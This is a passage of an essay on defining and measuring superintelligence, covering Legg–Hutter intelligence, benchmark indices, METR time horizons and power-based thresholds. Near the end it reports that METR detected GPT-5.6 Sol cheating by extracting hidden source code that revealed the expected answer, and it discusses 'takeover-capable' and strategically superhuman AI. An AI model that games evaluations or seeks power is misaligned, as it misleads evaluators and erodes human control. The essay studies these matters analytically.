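The weights can swap because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. A language with a built-in command for chess can describe chess very briefly, while another needs pages of rules. Legg and Hutter's formula requires a choice of reference machine, which is in effect a programming language. Switching machines changes K by no more than the length of a program that translates between the two, but in this example a change of one bit for each environment is enough to reverse the ranking.

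Legg and Hutter acknowledged the problem. They expected the choice among simple reference machines to matter little for highly intelligent agents, but they did not prove it. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless the choice of machine is restricted. Leike and Hutter (2015) then proved how bad the bias can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*.

The main construction is a reference machine that makes a certain trap very easy to describe. In the trap, the world behaves normally as long as the agent follows one fixed policy, such as doing nothing. If the agent ever departs from that policy, it never receives any reward again. An AIXI built on this machine assigns the trap such a high probability that it keeps to the policy for as long as it expects even a little reward from doing so, and therefore never discovers whether the trap is real. If the policy is terrible,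 this AIXI will score close to the minimum on any ordinary version of the measure.

The reference machine can be chosen to distort the measure as well as the agent. Suppose it gives a weight of 0.999 to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to the maximum reward. AIXI then scores below 0.001, while every policy that starts with a different action scores above 0.999. Leike and Hutter also prove that any policy a computer can run, including doing nothing, gets arbitrarily close to the top score on some reference machine. They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is subjective.

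Leike and Hutter call these machines unnatural. A defender of the measure would like to exclude them, but nobody has found a satisfactory rule. A 2010 attempt looked for the machines that other machines can most easily simulate, but the calculation had no solution. Another rule would require a short translation to and from some standard machine, but someone would then have to choose that machine. Someone therefore still has to choose the weights, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect.

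An AI could avoid this problem on a fixed list of human tasks by doing at least as well as people at every one. But Leike and Hutter prove that no agent can have such a lead over another across all computable environments. Whenever two policies make different choices, some environment rewards the first choice forever and punishes the second. An AI could therefore surpass people at everything they care about and still do worse than them in an environment designed to punish its choices.

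Some researchers would still define intelligence by success but change which tasks count or how much they count. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring how well an agent makes decisions in many environments, but rejects simplicity as a reason for the weights given to them. Genewein and colleagues mention limiting the measure to tasks of current and future human interest. Under a strict limit, AIXI would lose many of its proven advantages, but the score would be closer to what people mean when they ask whether a machine is more intelligent than they are.

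### Was Stalin the most intelligent person ever?

In May 2026, a podcaster recounted having defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. Someone had pointed out that, by this definition, the most intelligent people alive would be the heads of the most powerful governments, and Stalin would be the most intelligent person who ever lived. The podcaster conceded that the definition equated intelligence with power.

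The objection is valid against the sentence. In ordinary speech, a dictator has the ability to achieve goals in many areas, since he can have a canal dug, a book banned or a rival shot. The sentence does not exclude what he achieves through the army and the police.

This objection doesn't work against the formula, which compares how people would do from the same positions. Suppose a ruler achieves 0.8 of what he wants and a clerk achieves 0.3. The formula also requires scores for the clerk as ruler and the ruler as clerk. If those are 0.9 and 0.2, then with equal weights the clerk ranks higher, averaging 0.6 to the ruler's 0.5. The historical record contains only the first two of these four scores, so Stalin's achievements in office cannot show where he would rank.

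His rise to office is better evidence about his policy, because he was a cobbler's son and began with little power of his own. But it is still weak evidence, since thousands of ambitious revolutionaries began with about as little. Looking only at the one who succeeded exaggerates how much of his success was due to skill, just as the survivor of the $10 game looks shrewder than he was.

In many environments, policies that are good at acquiring power score higher on the formula, because the best way to earn a large reward later is to gain money or allies first. The score excludes only power that the agent was given at the start. A high score does not show that a policy would gain power in today's world, where the same podcaster thinks authority and trust matter more than clever scheming.

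The computer scientist John McCarthy defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", as quoted in *Universal Intelligence*. This definition excludes non-computational means of achieving goals, such as an army.

### Dividing success by resources

Another way to keep wealth out of the score is to count it against the agent. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed measuring an agent by the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the agent's own preferences, as the one it achieved. This requires a list of possible outcomes and the agent's ranking of them. The score, in bits, is the number of times one would have to halve the full set of outcomes to reach that share. An outcome in the top 1/1,024 scores 10 bits, because ten halvings leave 1/1,024 of the set, and an outcome in the top 1/65,536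 scores 16 bits.

By itself, this measure has the same weakness as the sentence about achieving goals, because wealth and power also help people reach unlikely outcomes. Yudkowsky addressed this the next day in *Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization*. According to a summary of that post, measuring intelligence requires dividing optimisation power by the resources needed, or by the amount of earlier optimisation that went into the system. An agent that reaches the top 1/1,024 of outcomes with one unit of resources gets 10 bits per unit. An agent that reaches the top 1/65,536 with four units gets only 4 bits per unit, so it counts as less intelligent even though it achieved a rarer outcome.

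This comparison is fair only if the ratio stays about the same as the budget grows, and often it doesn't. If the first agent also received four units but could reach only 12 bits, it would get 3 bits per unit and fall behind the second agent. Blind guessing, for example, takes an average of 1,024 tries to find an outcome in the top 1/1,024, and 65,536 tries to find one in the top 1/65,536. The longer search yields 16 bits instead of 10 but uses 64 times as many tries, so its bits per try are about forty times lower. The same procedure would seem far less intelligent just because it ran longer. Giving every agent the same budget avoids this distortion and is closer to what Legg and Hutter do.

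Choosing a baseline is another difficulty. *How to measure optimisation power* calculates that a one-in-a-million outcome is worth 19.9 bits, then objects that nobody has said what a million random tries would consist of. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* compares outcomes with what would happen by default if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. Using this default as the baseline could help separate intelligence from power. A king who gets a cooked dinner scores very high when compared with random arrangements of matter, because almost none of them contain one. But if his servants would have brought him dinner half the time without his asking, he scores only one bit compared with the default.

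The choice of which resources to divide by also matters. A person who can solve a problem for $5 does not become less intelligent on inheriting a million dollars, so the measure has to count what the agent needed rather than what it had. A reader commenting on *Economic Definition of Intelligence* made a deeper objection, that dividing by resources makes sense only for intermediate goals. Money is a resource because it could be spent on something else. An agent that spends everything it has on the only thing it ultimately wants has no other use for the money, so the reader saw no sense in asking how efficiently it was spent.

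Legg and Hutter reject the division for a different reason. They write that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call the rat more intelligent just because its brain is smaller. They treat efficiency, meaning the amount of intelligence obtained from each unit of computing, as a separate and worthwhile goal. Yudkowsky's *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* presents their definition alongside that of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who defines intelligence as the ability to make the best use of limited resources, including time.

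The two approaches can give opposite answers about the same machine. An AI that used a power station's output to solve problems no human could solve might be superintelligent by Legg and Hutter's definition but score poorly in bits per unit of resources. The ratio is useful for choosing between two algorithms, but the total matters more to someone worried about being outwitted, since an inefficient AI could still outwit them.

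### Measuring how fast a system learns

The AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019 that intelligence is a system's "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026) quotes his definition, which takes into account what the system knew beforehand, how much experience it had and how hard it was to generalise from that experience. If two programs begin with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at chess, one after ten thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. Chess skill that a programmer built in at the start does not count, because the system did not acquire it from experience.

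Fast learning also raises Legg and Hutter's score, but less directly. An agent that works out an environment quickly usually has more chances to collect rewards, so its total goes up. Unlike Chollet's measure, the score is not reduced for what the agent already knew. An agent that happens to start with the right habits for an environment does as well there as one that learns them instantly, although such luck seldom extends to many environments. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to produce new examples of a concept and treats the speed of learning as a separate dimension, so a system could be highly intelligent but learn slowly.

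Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, go further and make learning speed the goal of the whole field. They define "superhuman adaptable intelligence" as the capacity to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. They measure this by how quickly a system acquires new skills. A system that cannot yet repair an engine could still qualify if it would soon learn to repair one better than any mechanic.

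Goldfeder and colleagues first argue that human intelligence isn't general. Magnus Carlsen is widely regarded as the best chess player in history, yet a modern programmer can fairly easily write software that plays far better. They argue that people think he is good at chess only because humans are bad at it. People adapt very well to the kinds of task that mattered in their evolution, and don't notice the many other kinds. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence, and that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited amounts of all three.

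They also argue that no system with finite resources could do well across all computable environments, so Legg and Hutter's definition sets an impossible goal. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no single method is best for every problem. Legg and Hutter had already replied to a version of this argument by pointing out that the theorem depends on counting all environments equally, which their definition does not do. Finite resources are still a good reason for engineers to build specialised systems, but they are a weaker objection to the measure, because a scale can rank agents even if none of them gets near the top.

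Learning speed is easier to test than success in every computable environment, but it again depends partly on resources. If a company doubles its computing power and its system learns a skill in half the time, the system is more adaptable when measured by time, even though the way it learns hasn't changed. Counting examples instead of hours would avoid this, and would rank systems differently whenever one needs few examples but a lot of computing for each. Goldfeder and colleagues say that systems should acquire skills efficiently under realistic resource limits, but they don't specify those limits. They also don't say which tasks count as useful, so their definition, like the others, needs someone to choose the tasks.

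### Intelligence as "betterness"

The economist Robin Hanson complains more broadly that "intelligence" in these discussions means little more than general "betterness". If a machine's intelligence is its average success at everything, then saying that it succeeds because it is intelligent explains nothing. An economist could likewise add up everything that makes one city better than another, but nobody would expect a city to improve its roads and schools by acquiring more "betterness".

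Part of the reply is that the formula measures something narrower, since an agent gets no credit for a favourable starting point, while a city can be better because it is rich or has a good harbour. The score can also predict performance in environments it was not calculated from, because an agent that does well in a large random sample will probably do well in others drawn the same way. A summary of many abilities can be useful even when those abilities have no single common cause, and IQ scores may be an example.

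The complaint is stronger against arguments that treat the score as a cause. A new AI system could score 0.05 higher than the last because it is better at a thousand simple games, without being any better at designing AI systems, the skill that Good's intelligence explosion depends on.

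## Superintelligence as measured capability: what current tests show

Many people who test AI systems avoid the word "intelligence" and report capability under a stated protocol. This avoids Hanson's complaint about "betterness", since anyone who reads that a system fixes 60% of a given set of software bugs, with a browser and a $50 budget, knows what it is good at. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* adds that a word like "intelligence" can bring in assumptions from biology and lead to circular conclusions.

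On this view, a superintelligence is a system that scores far above people on the right tests. Testers must choose the tasks, the tools and budget to allow, the humans to compare the system with, the method for combining scores, and the score that counts as superintelligent. Two careful testers can make these choices differently and reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

### From a definition to a test

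Suppose a company claims its AI is superhuman at software engineering. A tester could have it fix bugs in public projects, where a program can score the fixes automatically, or design a new payment system, which experts might need days to judge. The AI may do much better on the bug fixes. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", and Goldfeder and colleagues object that nobody could assess this without an ever-growing set of benchmarks. Testers usually settle for a fixed list of tasks, so their verdict covers only those tasks.

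AI agents often beat people at small, cheap tasks but fall behind on expensive ones, so comparisons between them depend on the budget. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, measures this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI and a human would achieve the same improvement. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a 2026 trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. METR estimated, very roughly, that people need 16 hours of work to make the training 1% faster, at a cost of about $2,500. It then let six AI models spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The best of these models would therefore be a better buy than a person on a $1,000 budget, but a worse one on a $10,000 budget.

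METR's human baseline comes from timing skilled contractors who have about five years of relevant experience on average but are new to each task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likens them to a new hire or a freelancer, and says that professionals who already know a project would probably be quicker. An AI that outperforms these contractors may therefore still do worse than the person who wrote the code.

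### Three rules, three verdicts

Suppose a tester has made those choices and compared an AI with the best human in each of ten domains. The AI scores twice as high as the human in eight domains, 0.9 times as high in one and 0.3 times as high in the last.

| Rule | Calculation | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ratio | (8 × 2.0 + 0.9 + 0.3) ÷ 10 | 1.72 | Far above the best humans |
| Share of domains above human | 8 ÷ 10 | 80% | Superhuman in most domains, but not in "virtually all" |
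| Weakest domain | Lowest of the ten | 0.3 | Far below the best human |

The right rule depends on whether strengths can make up for weaknesses in the work. If a firm can give the AI's two weak kinds of task to a person, the average is a fair guide to the AI's worth. But the weakest domain may decide the outcome when the domains are parts of one job, as when an AI running a laboratory designs brilliant experiments but can't remember last week's results.

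The average also depends on what the tester counts. If the best human gets 90% of an exam right, no AI can score more than 1.11 times as much. But an AI that gets 95% makes half as many mistakes, so a tester who compares error rates can report from the same answers that it is twice as good. The other two rules are safer here, because an AI that is ahead of people stays ahead whether the tester counts right answers or mistakes.

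### Ten domains of human cognition

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a well-educated adult. It measures this across ten domains taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, which psychologists developed over a century by analysing which test results tend to correlate across people. Each domain counts for 10% of the score, and a system that passes everything scores 100%.

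| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

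Both models are now old, so neither total describes the current state of AI. The unevenness of the scores across abilities is more interesting than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories, so it had to relearn its context in every conversation.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that when the domains come from an existing theory, a system can't pass by doing well on a favourable subset. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe tasks instead of publishing a fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers. But graders then have to use their judgement, and two of them may report different totals for the same model.

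Hendrycks and colleagues regard reliance on search as a way of hiding a poor memory, whereas most testers would count Sonnet 4.6's higher score on Humanity's Last Exam with tools as a real gain in capability. They call such workarounds "capability contortions". Another example is feeding an entire codebase into a model's input because the model can't retain it from one day to the next. They try to measure the policy without help from the situation, so their score is closer to Bostrom's idea of better thinking than to a measure of what a system can do at work. The score doesn't fully remove the situation, though. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* objects that the definition leaves open whether prompted performance is enough, so a model that plans well only after a person tells it to could pass or fail depending on how the definition is read.

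The equal weights have drawn more criticism. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, imagines an AI that earns nine points for scoring 90% on speed but scores zero on memory storage. Reynolds doubts that anyone should call a system generally intelligent if it can't retain anything new.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the ordinary average with averages that penalise uneven scores. The geometric mean multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, so one very low score sharply reduces the result. The harmonic mean penalises low scores even more. In Fourati's version of the data, which differs by a point from the published total, GPT-5 scores 58% by the ordinary average, 16% by the geometric mean and 0% by the harmonic mean.

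The 16% is an artefact of how Fourati handles a zero. GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage, which makes its true geometric mean zero because the scores are multiplied together. Fourati replaces the zero with a tiny positive number. A number ten times larger would still be a negligible score, but it would raise the result to about 20%. Fourati also tries a hypothetical model that matches GPT-5 except for a score of 30% on memory storage. On the published figures, that change raises the ordinary average only from 57% to 60%, but the true geometric mean from 0% to about 54%. Fourati's preferred measure averages over the whole range of rules for combining scores, from lenient to harsh, and gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%.

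Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total score can mislead and recommend publishing the full profile beside it. They also define superintelligence, in words close to Bostrom's, but attach no number to it. They couldn't derive one from their score, because it gives full marks in mathematics both to a model that matches an excellent student and to one that proves new theorems.

### A scale with a level for superintelligence

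*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) defines numbered levels of autonomous AI (AAI). The scale starts at AAI-0, which covers scripted office automation, and reaches full AGI at AAI-4 and superintelligence at AAI-5.

To test for AAI-5, an evaluator sorts tasks into families and gives the same tasks to the AI and to teams of human experts, with the same price limits. For each family, the evaluator calculates a standardised margin:

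m = (q_AI − q_human) ÷ σ

Here q_AI and q_human are the average quality of the work on a scale from 0 to 1. The standard error, σ, shows how far the measured lead could be off by chance. It is the standard deviation of the differences between the AI and the experts across tasks, divided by the square root of the number of tasks. Chojecki suggests counting the AI as superhuman in a family if m is at least 2, or roughly 95% confidence that the two sides really differ.

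The AI must reach this margin in at least 95% of families. The same rule also requires the margin in every family, which makes the 95% threshold redundant, as Chojecki acknowledges. The AI from the ten-domain example would fail both requirements, since it leads in only 80% of domains.

This margin measures how certain the lead is, not how large it is. Suppose the AI averages 0.82 and the experts 0.80, and the per-task differences between them have a standard deviation of 0.10. With 25 tasks, σ is 0.02 and m is 1, so the AI fails. With 400 tasks, σ is 0.005 and m is 4, so the same AI passes easily with the same lead of 0.02. Good asked for a machine that was "far" better than people, but this rule doesn't require a large lead. An evaluator could also require a minimum lead, but would have to choose the minimum.

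The AI's rate of improvement must also not be falling in most families. It must score at least 0.9 for coordination, for the accuracy of its probability estimates and for the amount of good work it does per dollar. It must keep adding tools and revising itself, and its overall index must be two set steps above the AGI level. Several of these conditions have little to do with how well the AI performs on tasks. An AI that surpassed experts at everything would still fail if its developers had stopped it from modifying itself or if it cost too much to run.

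Chojecki also offers a proof that an AI at level AAI-3, or "baby AGI", will reach AAI-5 in finite time. The proof assumes that every margin still below the threshold grows by at least some fixed amount for each unit of resources. Anything that grows at a fixed minimum rate eventually passes any threshold, so the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption. Someone who expects progress to slow down would reject that assumption.

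### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Proposals like these need someone to run a long list of new tests. The research group Epoch AI instead combines results that already exist. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is based on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The method gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and predicts every score from them:

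score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the formula predicts a score of 50%. The slope controls how quickly scores rise as models improve. For example, on a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-5 (estimated capability 2.65) should score about 79%, and the older GPT-4o (1.77) about 39%.

A computer estimates C, D and α by adjusting them together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the actual ones. In the 2025 paper, these were 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as other models connect them. For example, if models X and Y were both tested on one benchmark, and Y and Z on another, Y's scores link X to Z.

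The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, because only the gap between capability and difficulty matters. Doubling all these values and halving the slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Epoch therefore has to fix two points by convention. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), the index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

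In its newsletter of 11 November 2026, Epoch gave Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174, five points above the previous leader, GPT-6 Astra. Within a week, GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, a slightly larger gap than the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Percentage differences between scores don't measure how much more capable one model is than another, because they depend on the two fixed points Epoch chose for the scale. Fable 5.2's score is 16% higher than GPT-5's 150, but if Epoch had set the fixed points at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the same results would have put Fable 5.2 at 74, which is 48% higher than GPT-5's 50.

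Ho and colleagues say that a single number per model is a simplification. They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involved images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. The predictions still fit fairly well overall, accounting for an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores.

The index has no point marked "superintelligent" because it compares models with benchmarks and with each other, not with people. Epoch could in principle include a person as another test-taker, but the best human on mathematics and coding benchmarks is probably not the same person. Epoch would therefore need to use either a real individual, who would be weak in many subjects, or an imaginary one who combines everyone's strengths. Even with a human score on the scale, the threshold for superintelligence would depend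 on what "far above" means.

The scale also becomes unreliable at the top. On a benchmark with a slope of 2, a model with capability 2 above the difficulty should score 98.2%, and one 3 above should score 99.8%. A few faulty questions could hide that difference. Distinguishing very strong models requires very hard benchmarks, and these don't stay hard for long. Ho and colleagues listed FrontierMath Tier 4 among the most challenging in late 2025. By September 2026, QbitAI reported, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version and Epoch had declared it saturated, meaning too easy to separate the best models.

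### METR's time horizon

METR measures AI capability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, since the two hours describe how hard the task is for a person.

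METR's 228 tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people seconds and the longest about 30 hours. METR pays people to attempt a task, ignores the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Each AI then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = a − b × log₂(t)

In this formula, t is the time a human takes in minutes and p is the AI's chance of success, so p ÷ (1 − p) is its odds. The value of a reflects how able the AI is, and b is how quickly its odds fall as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the odds are 1 and their logarithm is zero, so the horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes.

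Suppose a is 5.545 and b is 0.693. The horizon is then 2⁸, or 256 minutes, a little over four hours. With this value of b, the odds of success double each time the task gets half as long. They are two to one at 128 minutes and four to one, or an 80% chance, at 64 minutes. A 99% chance requires odds of 99 to one, so the task has to be shorter than three minutes. An employer who can easily check the AI's work might care about the four-hour figure, but one who can't check it should care more about the three-minute figure.

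METR publishes horizons for 50% and 80% success but not for 99%. METR (2026) estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with almost no faulty ones. If errors made 2% of the tasks impossible, even a perfect AI would score only 98%, and its measured 99% horizon would be zero.

A model with a 50% success rate can still succeed consistently at some tasks and fail consistently at others. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A user who knew which tasks were in which group could rely on it for the first third.

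METR's estimates have risen quickly. In the table, the figures for the first three models come from METR (2026), the Opus 4.6 figure from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the Mythos Preview figure from The Decoder.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
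| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The intervals are wide at the top because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR labels all measurements above that length unreliable. It published an update with longer tasks on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also finds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", in the words of its full title.

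The human times are least reliable for the longest tasks, the range that current models have reached. In the version with 228 tasks, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and it relied on estimates for the rest. The results also depend on which tasks are included. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214, and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the new tasks and to chance.

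Equal jumps on the chart may also represent unequal progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. A model that goes from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one has therefore improved much less than one that goes from 30 minutes to five hours, although both horizons grew tenfold. Nguyen and Fithian also see no reason to expect difficulty to rise steadily for tasks longer than those in the current tests. The horizon could rise from a month to a year with little real improvement, or stall while models get much better.

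METR's chart has no "superintelligent" mark, and the way METR measures difficulty would make one hard to add. It rates each task by how long a human takes to do it, which can be measured only if somebody has completed the task. An AI therefore gets no credit for doing something no person can do. The bar that Genewein and colleagues set, 200,000 person-years of work, doesn't supply a threshold either, because METR's tasks are self-contained jobs for one person, and it doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. Most work that takes months involves other people, so METR considers it risky to guess what a horizon of months or years would mean in practice.

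METR's time horizon and Epoch's index agree fairly well where they overlap. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Their conversion formula gives GPT-5 a horizon of about 181 minutes, between METR's older and newer estimates. This agreement is some evidence that both measure a real ability, but it is weaker evidence about ability in general, because both rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

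### What the scores leave out

A model can score below its ability because of poor scaffolding. When METR changed testing systems, it ran the same tasks on both. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on the old system and 78 on the new one, and METR found that its success rate was significantly higher on the old one. Testers try to draw out a model's best performance, but they can't show that no better setup exists, so a score is better evidence that a model can do something than that it can't.

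High scores can also mislead. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR concluded that the measured horizon depended heavily on how it treated runs with cheating. Under Legg and Hutter's definition, a system that finds a shortcut to its reward has succeeded. A capability test, however, needs a rule about which shortcuts count, and that rule can change the result considerably.

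A larger gap concerns work that has no answer key. Lee notes that real workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and people, that the goal may change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did the work well. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested one skill of this kind by showing models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and checking whether they preferred the same proposals as experts. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, newer models scored close to chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

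These results suggest that AI models' judgement about research has not kept pace with their scores on checkable tasks. But a test like TASTE could never identify a superintelligence, because it scores agreement with experts. An AI with better judgement than the experts would sometimes disagree with them and be marked wrong when it was right. To detect its better judgement, someone would have to fund both proposals in each pair and see which led to better research.

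In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, real tasks from Epoch's own operations. None met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. That standard is a competent colleague, which is far lower than the one Good and Bostrom had in mind, someone better than the best expert. The result comes from one organisation, and the models may have fallen short partly because they lacked its staff's knowledge of past projects and of each other. A new employee also lacks this knowledge at first, but can pick it up over the following months.

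## Superintelligence as power

A capability score measures what a system can do under conditions a tester has chosen. Outside the test, other people set the conditions, and some may work against the system. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that AI's effects depend on power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment.

They begin with a common picture of superintelligence, in which species are ranked on a scale of intelligence and AI eventually rises far above humans. They object that intelligence isn't well defined across species, let alone measurable on a single scale. Instead, they trace the history of humanity's power and credit its growth to technology rather than intelligence.

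A chimpanzee and a person in the same forest have different minds, while a person today and one from 50,000 years ago have similar minds but different tools. Human history therefore shows how much tools matter. It can't show that minds don't matter, because minds barely vary in it, and chimpanzees, whose minds do differ from ours, have never developed technology such as power stations.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, attributes humanity's control over its environment to abilities such as planning, learning and cooperating, combined with the culture and technology people inherit. He notes that a single human with no education or equipment would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

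Narayanan and Kapoor's short definition of power omits choice as well as resistance. They give humanity's effect on the climate as a sign of its power, but nobody set out to warm the planet. Carlsmith points out that the problem is still getting worse, though scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896. The warming climate shows that humanity can modify its environment on a huge scale without controlling the result, which falls short of power if power means changing one's surroundings *as one chooses*.

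In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many of the limits on an AI's power are, and should be, outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on technology from the mid-twentieth century, although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Smarter software would not by itself change the institutions that keep the old system in place. Security engineers impose such limits on purpose when they give each program access only to what it needs for its task.

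Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but they call superintelligence incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. They think capability can lead to power, and power to loss of control, but that people can prevent capability from turning into power.

### Thresholds that include power

Other writers also use a threshold, but base it on power. Carlsmith says an AI has "advanced capability" if it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring significant power in today's world. His examples are scientific research, engineering, hacking, persuasion, and business, military or political strategy. The AI may consist of many smaller systems, as long as together they could automate the tasks almost completely. It doesn't have to be an AGI, and it could be bad at everything that brings no power.

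The state of the world determines which tasks are on the list. Hacking brings power because banks and electricity grids run on software, and it would have brought none in 1900. The AI agents that settled the question about fluid flow outdid the best mathematicians at a research task. That alone would not meet Carlsmith's standard, because proving the theorem gives little control over anything, and one result is far from automating scientific research.

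Carlsmith deliberately sets a threshold low enough to include some systems that might not be very threatening. He says he has yet to hear of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists. Such a threshold is hard to find partly because an AI's success in seeking power depends on the opposition it faces as well as its own ability. His definition selects tasks for their relevance to power but measures only skill at them, so an AI could meet it even while confined to a sealed computer.

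*Not all capabilities will be created equal*, an online post, proposes watching for "strategically superhuman" agents, which are AI agents better than the best groups of humans at strategic action in the real world. The relevant skills are those of leading executives, officers and statesmen, such as predicting what people will do, building coalitions, and acquiring resources over several years. An agent could lack many other skills and still qualify. For example, if it couldn't solve a Rubik's Cube, it could pay someone to do it. An agent confined to a perfect simulation would not qualify, because it would have no effect on the outside world and therefore no strategic power.

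One reader objected that people will use AI too, which raises the standard an agent has to beat, so AI could become arbitrarily powerful without ever crossing the threshold. The writer who proposed the term accepted this possibility and agreed that people might in principle stay ahead by improving their own strategic abilities. But the writer had little hope of this, because an AI could copy most of the methods people used to improve themselves, apart from biological ones.

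"Takeover-capable AI" is a more direct term. One version covers any AI that would have more than a 25% chance of taking over if nobody else had powerful AI. The AI could take over with human partners, for instance by helping its developers seize power. A critic replied that existing systems might already qualify. A company or country that could count on nobody else having powerful AI would gain a huge advantage as soon as it built better systems, and that might be enough for a 25% chance. Whether an AI qualified would then depend mostly on the assumption about rivals and very little on what the AI can do.

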